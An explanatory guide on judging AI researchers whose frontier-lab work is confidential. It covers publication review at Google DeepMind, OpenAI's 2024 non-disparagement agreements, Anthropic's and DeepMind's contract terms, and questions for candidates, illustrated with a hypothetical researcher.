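# Assessing AI researchers whose frontier-lab work is unpublished or confidential

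## Why outsiders cannot see much of the work done at frontier AI labs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They employ many of the field's researchers, and much of what those researchers produce never leaves the company. Staff typically sign a confidentiality agreement (NDA) that forbids them to disclose specified information, and the company decides which of their results they may publish. Employers, funders, universities and agencies normally judge researchers by their published papers, but someone leaving a frontier lab may have few or none. These evaluators must then rely on other evidence.

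Karin Dahl, a hypothetical candidate, spent three years as a safety researcher at a frontier lab and has applied to lead a small team at a public research institute. Her CV lists one public paper, on which she is the fourth of eleven authors. It also lists three pieces of work that she cannot show the institute: safety tests she ran on two models before the company released them, an internal tool she built to search records of model behaviour for signs of deception, and an unreleased study she wrote of a weakness in the company's safety training.

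For each line on Karin's CV, the institute has to establish that the work existed, that it was good, and that she did it. A published paper provides some evidence of all three. It shows that the work exists, it lets readers check the methods, and its author list ties the result to particular people. That tie is loose, since the fourth of eleven authors may have designed the central experiment or may have supplied a dataset. Without a paper, the institute may need separate evidence for each point, because evidence for one need not help with the others. A former manager might confirm that the search tool existed without ever having used it. The whole lab might have relied on the tool even though a colleague wrote most of it, and Karin might have done all of the unreleased study herself but done it badly.

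This problem affects rival labs, start-ups, university departments, foundations that fund safety research, and government bodies that need staff with experience of large models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports findings from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten AI companies. Zeki found that, of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the remaining 40% elsewhere. A rival lab has people who do similar work and can make a fair guess at what Karin's three lines involved, but a foundation or a ministry often has nobody who can.

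The institute could turn Karin down because one paper in three years looks like very little work. If she is good, that would be a serious mistake, since Nolan notes that only a relatively small group of people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. It could also appoint her on the strength of her employer's name, and give a team and a budget to someone who mostly watched others work. The name is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the lab's staff may be new. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount grew by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If Anthropic kept to that average over the past year, at least three in five of its research and engineering staff had been there for less than twelve months.

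### Reasons for not publishing

The most obvious reason is that much of what a lab learns about training a model would save a rival time and money. The lab may therefore treat it as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law protects trade secrets even where no contract exists. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, and Google was then slow to profit from it. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

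A company may also hold back a paper that reveals no technique because its findings are unwelcome. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind researchers described the company holding back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* explains that the company did not want to appear hostile by publishing the vulnerabilities of other firms' systems. This may be only an occasional nuisance for most researchers, but it is more serious for safety researchers, because their job is to find faults in models, and a company has more reason to keep quiet about more serious faults. Their published papers may therefore cover only the milder part of what they found.

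Some results are dangerous to publish. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model had rapidly discovered thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted the full version to a small group of trusted partners, as Sherwood News reported. A detailed account of how to elicit such behaviour from a model would help attackers as well as other scientists. But the same document is often dangerous, embarrassing and commercially valuable. Karin's study describes a way around the company's safety training. Publishing it would help people misuse the model, embarrass the company and show competitors something about how the training works. If the company says it is withholding the study to prevent misuse, it may be sincere, but outsiders cannot check.

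Finally, much of the work at a lab was never going to become a paper, including training runs, internal software, and the tests staff carry out before a release. In *Career Update*, a post about his move from DeepMind to Anthropic, the well-known security researcher Carlini (2025) writes that the prevailing view at Anthropic is that training the best models and designing products are important but are not research, so the company does not publish them. He adds that every company also needs people to build good practices the research community already knows into its product. Two of Karin's three lines of work, her search tool and her pre-release tests, are of this kind. No manager blocked a paper on either, because she never had reason to write one.

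People can move into this kind of work without changing employer. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, contributed to a Nobel Prize, and its paper has 29 authors. By August 2026, 13 of them had left. Over the previous year, the company had also reassigned most of the original authors, some to projects connected with Gemini, its main family of commercial models, according to Nolan. One former DeepMind engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." After such a move, a researcher may stop publishing for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

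### Publication review

Publication review is a lab's internal process for deciding whether and when staff may publish. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review, making some details of the process public. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted. The change goes back to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

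News coverage suggests that publication at Google DeepMind works roughly as follows. A researcher submits a draft inside the company. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), several people have to approve it, and the company is reluctant to approve studies that could benefit competitors or that show Gemini to be weaker than a rival's model. The company can embargo a paper on generative AI for up to six months if it considers the paper strategically sensitive. Some papers never get permission. Approved papers then go to a conference or journal, where review takes further months.

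Suppose Karin's lab had the same rules and she finished her study in January. If all went well, with two months for approvals and a full embargo, she could submit it in September and it might be in print early the next year. Until then, an outsider could not tell whether the paper was awaiting approval, under embargo, refused by management, or never written. Her NDA covers the draft, so she cannot send it to the institute as a sample of her work.

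DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. According to Nolan, it replied that it remained committed to publishing research, and ITdaily reports that it said it still shared a lot of its work with the academic world. It does publish a lot. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page, which presents only a selection, listed 269 items by late November 2026, including a September paper on hidden backdoors in the design of AI models that can leak other users' data. An evaluator should therefore not assume that all sensitive work goes unpublished. But the count covers only published papers, and the scientists' complaint was about particular kinds of paper. ITdaily quotes one of them calling a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher", though their accounts are anonymous and outsiders cannot verify individual cases.

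Carlini's account is valuable because he put his name to it and it appeared on 5 March 2025, almost four weeks before the newspaper's. He had spent seven years at Google Brain and then DeepMind, working on attacks on machine-learning systems. His public record looked healthy, and he expected readers to be surprised to hear of any obstacle. They could not see, he wrote, that he had managed to write his papers only through a "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say." Approval had become considerably harder to get over several years, which he traced to a disagreement with the leadership over two principles: that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that papers should be free of publicity gloss and lawyerly hedging. The disagreement over the second principle suggests that review at DeepMind affected the wording of papers as well as their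 release.

This is one man's testimony, and he left out the specifics of his internal complaints because, he said, he saw no compelling public interest in them. Others may have less choice about what they leave out. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that in November 2026 DeepMind employees were still disputing a lifetime ban on criticism in their older contracts, although Google says it does not apply the ban to former staff.

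Even so, his account helps in interpreting a list of publications. He could push to publish because he was able to leave, which he says was a privilege. A researcher in her first job, perhaps on a visa, would have been unwise to try it. Two people at the same lab may therefore do equally good work and leave with very different lists, partly because one was more senior or more willing to push. The same is true of people at different companies. Carlini expected Anthropic to let him publish safety research because safety should not be a competitive advantage, but he also wrote that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

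### How much the labs do publish

Most AI companies publish very little research, but a few publish a great deal. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google's researchers wrote nearly one in seven of industry's AI papers over about a decade. Among some 160 companies outside the leading group, the median was two papers and the mean was nine. By comparison, the ten most productive universities published between 320 and 420 papers each.

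Younger companies also differ in how often their published work is cited. One ranking of AI start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more, which excludes Google, uses total citations, an imperfect measure of how important their published work is. OpenAI came first and Anthropic seventh, behind firms such as Hugging Face and Waymo that few people would call frontier labs.

These figures describe companies and are poor guides to individuals. Citations accumulate over many years, so OpenAI's first place may be largely due to older papers, and it does not show what a researcher who joined in 2023 had permission to release. Readers also cannot tell from a large total who did the work, particularly when a paper credits the company instead of naming individuals. If Karin's former employer ranks high in such a table, the institute learns that some people there could publish at some time, so it has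 reason to ask her about her own team and the years she worked there.

### Departures and paid leave

More of these researchers are now changing jobs. According to Zeki figures reported by Nolan, DeepMind hired about twelve research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only roughly two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, though the data cannot show that the rules caused it. Current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also pointed to low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. ITdaily reported, however, that some people left directly because of the rules. In those cases, a candidate may be looking for a new job because they could publish so few papers.

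Leaving a lab can lengthen the gap in a researcher's public record. DeepMind uses noncompete clauses, which keep departing employees from joining a rival for a set period, and pays their salaries in the meantime, an arrangement known in Britain as garden leave. The period is a full year for some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), and one former employee suggested that few employers want to sign someone who cannot start for a year. Google replied that its contracts are in line with market standards and that it uses noncompetes selectively because the work is sensitive. California does not enforce such clauses, but Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, allows them if they are reasonable. Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California for this reason.

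The delays add up. If Karin had worked at DeepMind in London under a twelve-month clause, published her one paper in the middle of 2024 and resigned a year later, a rival lab looking at her CV in the summer of 2026 would find nothing public for two years. She would have worked throughout the first year on the tests, the tool and the unreleased study, then spent the second on full pay while her contract barred her from joining that lab.

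## The OpenAI departure agreements of 2024 and similar terms at other labs

Garden leave lasts a year at most, but some contract terms last for life. A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. An NDA is narrower because it protects only information. Karin's NDA stops her from describing the weakness she found in her lab's safety training. She may still tell the institute that the lab's published safety policy is too lax, but a non-disparagement clause could forbid that too.

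Evaluators routinely ask candidates why they left their last job and what they thought of the work there. Until May 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew that the company had been asking departing employees to agree not to criticize it, which could keep them from answering these questions honestly.

### How OpenAI used equity

That month several senior people resigned from OpenAI, including the two leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. Outsiders speculated about the reasons, but hardly any former employees were talking. Piper (2024) offered an explanation for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a story for the news site Vox. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement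 existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper estimated was probably worth millions of dollars.

Vested equity means shares or similar units an employee has already earned. A technology company typically promises a new employee a block of equity and hands it over in stages as she works. Business Insider explained that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, because staff accept a lower salary in the hope that the company will grow. Suppose an employee joined OpenAI with a $2 million grant, spread evenly over four years, and left after three. She would normally lose the last $500,000, but OpenAI's terms also put at risk the $1.5 million she had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

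A second story by Piper, published in Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. Each received a separation letter, and those with vested units had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep them. The exit papers also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the duty to keep that ban secret. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. In that time, the employee had to find a lawyer and decide whether to give up the freedom to criticize the company in order to keep units that could be worth millions.

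A contract normally requires each side to give something, but Vox found that OpenAI offered these departing employees only the equity they already owned in exchange for their silence. The documents governing the holding company for staff equity also gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a former employee's units or block their sale. The power to block a sale may have worried people as much as the power to cancel, because OpenAI was privately owned and staff depended on sales that the company arranged. Someone excluded from those sales would still have owned the units but could not have turned them into cash.

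The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to take the ban on criticism into account. If Karin had signed and then applied to the institute in early 2024, the panel would have asked why she left. She could have praised OpenAI or said she wanted a change, but she could not have said that she disagreed with its safety decisions or that a contract prevented her from answering. She would have seemed evasive, and the panel would have had no way to guess why.

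### The apologies and the signatures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on Saturday 18 May. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, adding that the company had never taken any back. According to Gizmodo, he apologised for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. In a message to staff that also leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

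The documents that Vox published four days later made these accounts harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the equity holding company dated 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement itself.

The signatures are not equally strong evidence of what the signers knew. Altman's shows that he approved the document, but a chief executive signs many long legal documents, and he may not have read the relevant passages or known how his staff were using them. Gizmodo nonetheless took the papers as a suggestion that he did know. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence, because the letter he signed told leavers in one plain sentence that they had to sign a release to keep their units. It is hard to see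 how he could have read that sentence and missed the threat.

### The release of 23 May 2024

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in a message that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI said it would remove the language from its exit papers and release former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to people who had worked hard for the company.

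OpenAI says that it never carried out the threat, and reports from the time describe pressure on leavers but no one who lost units. Carrying it out would have been a public-relations disaster, and some leavers may have guessed as much. Others may have signed without noticing the clause. The agreement's effect on each person therefore depended on what she had read and how much risk she could bear, which outsiders cannot see. A cautious person with most of her savings in OpenAI units had good reason to keep quiet even if she thought a lawsuit unlikely. If a former employee said nothing critical about OpenAI before the release on 23 May 2024, that is very weak evidence that she had no criticisms.

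Bloomberg reported that the release applied to a majority of past employees, but that OpenAI excepted cases in which "the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. The exception could have been meant to protect former employees. Someone who left after a quarrel, for example, may have bargained for OpenAI's promise and would have lost it if the company had simply dissolved the agreement. But OpenAI could have released her from her obligation while keeping its own, and its statement did not offer that.

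OpenAI did not say how many people had mutual clauses. These clauses are probably more common among senior employees and people who left in a dispute, since a junior employee given a standard form and a week to sign it has little chance to negotiate. If so, the people still bound include some of those who knew most about how the company made decisions. A mutual clause also affects references, because a former manager may be withholding criticism of the researcher.

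The release also left the duty of confidentiality in place. If Karin had been one of the people OpenAI released, she could then have told the institute that her managers neglected safety, but she still could not have shown it the study that made her think so.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the complaint to regulators

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the departure agreement. He told Piper that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. The New York Times later reported that the equity he had been ready to give up was worth about $1.7 million. He kept the equity because the message of 23 May covered people who had not signed, but he could not have known that would happen when he decided.

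Kokotajlo's case shows that refusal was possible, but it is weak evidence of how a typical employee would have chosen. Someone with children, debts or an insecure visa might have held the same opinion of OpenAI and signed. An evaluator who admires Kokotajlo's refusal should still be slow to treat a signature as evidence of weak principles.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to warn about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying press coverage alleged little. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the charges may have seemed thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them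 to say more. That is plausible, but they may also have had little more to say, and readers of the letter could not tell which was true. Evaluators face the same problem when a candidate speaks in generalities.

Anonymous whistleblowers then complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as the Washington Post reported in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any government whistleblower reward. US securities rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting violations to the commission. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures. Piper's stories had mainly been about what departing employees could tell the public. If the allegation was right, some staff may have believed that they could not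 speak to regulators either.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The OpenAI story led people to ask about other labs. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information he could not share.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum a few days later. He said the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing equity by criticising it. But he said it had included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He now thought this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June.

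Severance is money that a company offers a departing employee, usually beyond what it owes her. If Anthropic had offered Karin three months' pay on a salary of $300,000 in exchange for not criticising the company, she could have turned down the $75,000 and kept everything she had earned. In the OpenAI example, refusing put $1.5 million of her own pay at risk. The difference matters when judging how freely someone signed, although $75,000 is hard to refuse without another job lined up. But a candidate who gave up her right to criticise in exchange for severance is just as restricted in what she may say as one who gave it up under threat.

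McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, disagreed that his had been unclear. He wrote that it very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms, and that he saw no way to misread it. He added that Anthropic had since released him.

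Both men may have been describing real documents, since McCandlish spoke only of some agreements and Nanda only of his own. Nanda's account is good evidence that at least one Anthropic agreement was secret by design, because he had signed it and was bound by it, and Anthropic could easily have contradicted him. If so, "unclear" is too mild a word for what his contract required. McCandlish may not have known about agreements like Nanda's, much as Altman said he had not known about OpenAI's. Outsiders can't assume that a founder of either company knows what its legal department has been sending to departing employees.

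McCandlish's promise also had a gap, since he said only that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised concerns about safety at the company. A former employee who wanted to say that her manager took credit for other people's work could not be sure the promise protected her, though a hiring panel would want to know about the manager's conduct. Nanda's individual release was more useful to him than the general promise because he no longer had to work out which criticisms were about safety.

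### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

Many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The clause bound them for life, even after they left. New recruits had no vested equity for the company to threaten, but they had an offer to lose from one of the most admired laboratories in the field, and they probably gave little thought to what they might want to say about it ten years later.

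Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in May 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through the grid, made the clause public. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, and decided to disregard the clause and speak to the BBC. She also gave a series of interviews for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but found the prospect of a lawsuit "different". As a former engineer, she would have to pay for her own defence against Google, whose parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion.

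Her colleagues then checked their own contracts for the same clause, prompted by the resignation of two researchers in October over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some had evidently forgotten the clause or never taken it in, so a candidate who tells an evaluator in good faith that she is free to speak may be wrong.

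Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, and the Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) says the newspaper read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. That is little evidence of how most of the staff feel. But the clause clearly exists, because Google responded by saying what it would do about it.

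The staff's main objection is that the clause could keep researchers from warning the public about AI. One of them told the Post that speaking out is often the only way people learn of harms and potential harms. Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." But Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting, and that news articles she shared internally were deleted if they contained the word "genocide", on the ground that company policy forbade aggressive language. This is her account, and it concerns a political dispute more than a technical one, but if it is accurate, staff could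 not rely on internal discussion as a substitute for speaking publicly.

A Google executive told the company's British staff that it does not apply the clause to former employees. A spokesperson confirmed that new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment, Radar Digital reported. New recruits apparently still may not criticise the company publicly while they work there, but many employers expect that, and the restriction ends when they leave. The A.V. Club calls the clause an NDA, which may mislead readers, because Google's concessions concern criticism and former employees must still keep its technical secrets.

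Staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well. An executive's assurance gives them some protection, because Google would look very bad if it sued after telling its whole British workforce that it would not. But the executive may leave or the company may change its mind, and the clause will still be in the signed contracts. One employee told the Post that if Google cannot enforce the clause or does not intend to, its only purpose is "to basically intimidate people." If Google does not intend to sue, it would lose little by deleting the clause.

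Employees also disagree with Google about how much the clause matters in law. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing when doing so is in the public interest, even after they have left, and a contract cannot remove that protection. Radar Digital cautions that the protection depends on specific requirements and does not cover all public criticism. A researcher who reports that her company is endangering people's health may well be covered, but one who says that its research has become mediocre is almost certainly not, and she would have only the executive's word that Google will leave her alone.

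Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn cites no confirmation from Google, so evaluators should assume for now that the old contracts stand. Google has not said how many people they cover, though about 1,200 London employees are due to vote on whether to form a union. Even if they vote in favour, the union might not be able to negotiate these terms, since DeepMind argues that it could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

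Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier labs and found none with a clause that restrictive. She may be right about the contracts now in force, but OpenAI's old agreement was harsher because it also lasted for life, was secret and put earned pay at risk. McCandlish's statement shows that Anthropic also once used non-disparagement terms in some contracts outside the United States. The table shows how the three companies' terms differed.

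| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When signed | On leaving, under a provision dating from 2019 | On leaving, with severance; on joining, in some contracts outside the US | On joining, in British employment contracts |
| What was at stake | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars | Severance pay, but not vested equity | The job itself, then the risk of a lawsuit |
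| Whether secret | Yes, including the agreement's existence | Explicitly so in Nanda's case; "unclear" in some agreements, according to McCandlish | No secrecy reported; Liguori made her contract public |
| Who was released | Most former staff, on 23 May 2024, except those with mutual clauses | Nanda, individually; for others, a promise not to enforce the terms against safety concerns | Nobody formally; Google says it does not apply the clause to former staff, and new contracts end the ban on departure |

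## Finding out what a candidate is bound by

Before judging Karin's work, the institute needs to know which contracts and laws limit what she may say about it. She may not know herself. In 2026, some Google DeepMind staff had to look up their contracts to find out whether they had signed a lifetime ban on criticism. More than one restriction can apply to the same document. Karin's NDA covers her unreleased study, trade-secret law probably protects it too, and she would also need the company's approval to publish it if she still worked at the lab. The table gives the usual position, though individual contracts differ.

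| Restriction | What it forbids | What it leaves free | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Disclosing the information the contract covers | Public facts, general skills, opinions that reveal nothing secret | As long as the contract states, often indefinitely | The company |
| Trade-secret law | Disclosing or using a company's valuable secrets, even without a contract | General skills and knowledge; confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking | As long as the information stays secret | The owner of the secret |
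| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even truthfully | Neutral or favourable remarks; describing one's own work, within the NDA | A set period or for life | The company, or both sides if the clause is mutual |
| Government classification | Telling anyone who lacks clearance and a need to know | Unclassified work | Until the government declassifies the material | The government only |
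| Export control | Passing controlled technology abroad or, under US rules, to some foreign nationals inside the country | Published research; sharing that needs no licence | As long as the technology is on the control list | The government, usually by granting a licence |
| A current employer's publication review | Publishing or presenting work the employer has not approved | Papers it has already approved | Until approval or departure, after which the NDA still applies | The employer |

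A lab cannot lift restrictions that governments impose. If Karin ran some of her pre-release tests with a security agency and the results were classified, she could be committing an offence by describing them, even with her former manager's permission. Export rules are easier to overlook. The United States can treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even when the conversation takes place on American soil, so a panel may need a licence to hear about such technology if even one member is foreign.

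Trade-secret law also carries criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who knowingly passes on a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner, can go to prison for up to ten years. An ordinary job interview is very unlikely to lead to a prison sentence, but a candidate who seems overcautious may just be following good legal advice.

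For most evaluators, the NDA and the non-disparagement clause matter most. An NDA limits the evidence of Karin's skill, because she cannot show the institute the study or the search tool. A non-disparagement clause limits what she may say about the company, so she could have signed one and still have many published papers to show.

The institute should therefore treat missing work and missing criticism as separate problems. If Karin cannot show the study, the institute needs other evidence that it was good. If she only praises her old lab, the institute should give that praise no weight until it knows whether she was free to criticise the lab. A ban on criticism matters much less to a start-up that wants her to build search tools than to a regulator that wants her to inspect the lab.

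### Questions for the candidate

The institute should send its questions in writing before the interview and put the same ones to every candidate who has worked at a company. This gives Karin time to find her contracts and consult a lawyer. The covering note should say that she may decline any question and that the institute does not want confidential information, since companies have sued over secrets that new hires brought with them. A sensible order is:

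1. Are you free to criticise your former employer in public, using only public information?
2. What may you tell us about your role, your dates and the general nature of your work?
3. Can you show us the wording of the terms that limit you, or the company's standard form?
4. Has the company released you from any of those terms? If so, is the release in writing, who signed it, and which terms does it name?
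5. If you promised not to criticise the company, did it also promise not to criticise you?
6. Do you still hold shares or units in the company, and does it control when you can sell them?
7. Do any other limits apply, such as a noncompete, a ban on recruiting former colleagues, classification or export control?
8. If you still work there, who has to approve a paper, talk or work sample before we see it?

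The question about criticism comes first because a candidate who is free to criticize can say yes without revealing anything. If a candidate declines to answer, the panel should not press her with questions 3 to 5, because she may have signed an agreement she is not allowed to mention.

The exact wording of a release matters. Former OpenAI employees compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published within days of the company's message of 23 May 2024. In one email, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could later change. Another email released its recipient only from the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff or business. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and was then head of research at METR, an outside testing group, received an informal email of release. Her original agreement could be changed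 only in writing signed by both parties, so she found the email's legal status unclear. A court might well hold OpenAI to its email, but someone whose job is to test OpenAI's models should not have to go to court to settle the question.

Question 5 matters because OpenAI's release did not cover mutual clauses. Piper, who had broken the story, wrote in the same comments that the people with mutual clauses included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, also guessed that they were the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Neither had seen a full list. If they were right, most junior candidates from OpenAI can expect to answer no, but a former executive should check.

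### When the clause is itself secret

OpenAI's old agreement required people to keep its terms confidential "now and forever". Someone still bound by it could not truthfully answer the institute's questions, but someone who had never signed it could say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was an attempt to use this difference.

The name comes from "warrant canaries". American intelligence agencies can force a telecommunications company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to tell anyone. Some companies therefore posted a statement on their websites that they had never received such an order. If one arrived, the company would delete the statement, and readers could infer what had happened. The post asked former OpenAI staff to say publicly, in a similar way, that they were free to criticise the company. As more people did so, the silence of the others would become more noticeable.

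An incomplete list of former OpenAI staff was compiled, along with an estimate that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Five were found to have publicly reported being released. The silence of the other 495 doesn't show that most of them were still bound, because people who had been released could also stay silent. Suppose that OpenAI had released 450 of 500 people and that 50 were still bound. Before anyone spoke, the chance that a given person was bound would be 10%. After five of the released people came forward, the chance for each silent person would be 50 in 495, or 10.1%. It would barely change because nearly everyone who was free to speak had stayed silent too.

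The comments on the post suggest several reasons why people who were free to speak kept quiet. One man, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce his release but noticed that he was still barred from admitting that the agreement had existed. He had to email the company's personnel department for permission, and he suspected that others were holding back for the same reason. Hilton thought that most people did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and that many did not want to criticise their old employer and so did not think their own position very important. Three senior people were also removed from the list of possible signatories in oversight posts because they reported never having signed, so an evaluator who took their silence as a sign of a gag would have been wrong about all three.

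Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone it said it would. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release. All of them later told her they were free, and many others had since confirmed the same. She had heard from nobody who was still bound, and she thought such a person would probably have contacted her anonymously. This is much better evidence than the public silence. But her contacts were people willing to talk to a journalist. One of the post's defenders was more worried that OpenAI had not released many key people, and her sample could have missed them.

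The canary works much better when an evaluator asks the question directly and in private, because a free candidate has an obvious reason to answer a prospective employer and much less reason to comment on a forum. Suppose the same 500 people applied for jobs and were asked question 1, and 430 of the 450 free ones said yes. Of the 70 who declined, 50 (71%) would be bound. If Karin declines, the institute can reasonably guess that she has signed something, but it should not hold this against her, since she may have signed under the kind of pressure that OpenAI applied.

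The idea has a legal weakness. A commenter on the post, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that warrant canaries depend on limits to the American government's power to make people speak, especially to make them say false things. Private contracts can require speech, and a future agreement might oblige a signatory to claim that she was free. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, and a company seems unlikely to sue someone for failing to lie. Still, a yes is stronger evidence if the candidate can also show the institute her contract or a signed release.

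### Posts that judge a former employer

The post expressed particular alarm that some of the people on its list now worked on AI policy or safety testing, including senior staff at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, an outside testing group. According to the post, it is hard to trust someone to evaluate or regulate AI while a contract bars them from sharing critical evaluations of a leading lab. One participant in the discussion called active non-disparagement obligations "clearly disqualifying" for most such jobs.

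This argument holds even if nobody has behaved badly. Suppose Karin joins a regulator and writes a mild report on her former lab. If readers know that her contract forbids her to criticise the lab, they cannot tell whether it did well or she softened her conclusions because of the contract. Another commenter argued that even if such a person truthfully swore that the agreement had never influenced her, outsiders would be unwise to believe her. If the agreement is also secret, readers do not know that they have a reason to be careful.

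Hilton, who had been under one of these agreements until shortly before and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought the authors had overstated the problem. He argued that people in oversight posts avoid attacking particular companies anyway, because they do not want to look partisan, and that disparagement is rarely part of the job. He also disputed the authors' view that a separate ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others covered almost anything that might harm the business. He thought it only barred former employees from stealing those relationships. The authors added a note saying they were not confident he was wrong.

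The text partly supports Hilton. It prohibited disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a sober test report does not obviously fit. But a cautious employee might worry about being first author of one that ranked OpenAI last, and her worry would affect the report whether or not a court would have agreed with her. Hilton accepted that the agreements were highly inappropriate, and that they did more damage the more prominent and credible the person was.

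Before accusing anyone of a serious breach of trust, one commenter wanted positive evidence, for example that an official had said something bland about OpenAI while knowing of something bad, and had kept quiet because of the non-disparagement clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. That standard is fair for an accusation, but outsiders can hardly ever meet it, because an NDA would usually explain the same silence. An employer deciding whom to appoint does not need to accuse anyone, so it can require less evidence.

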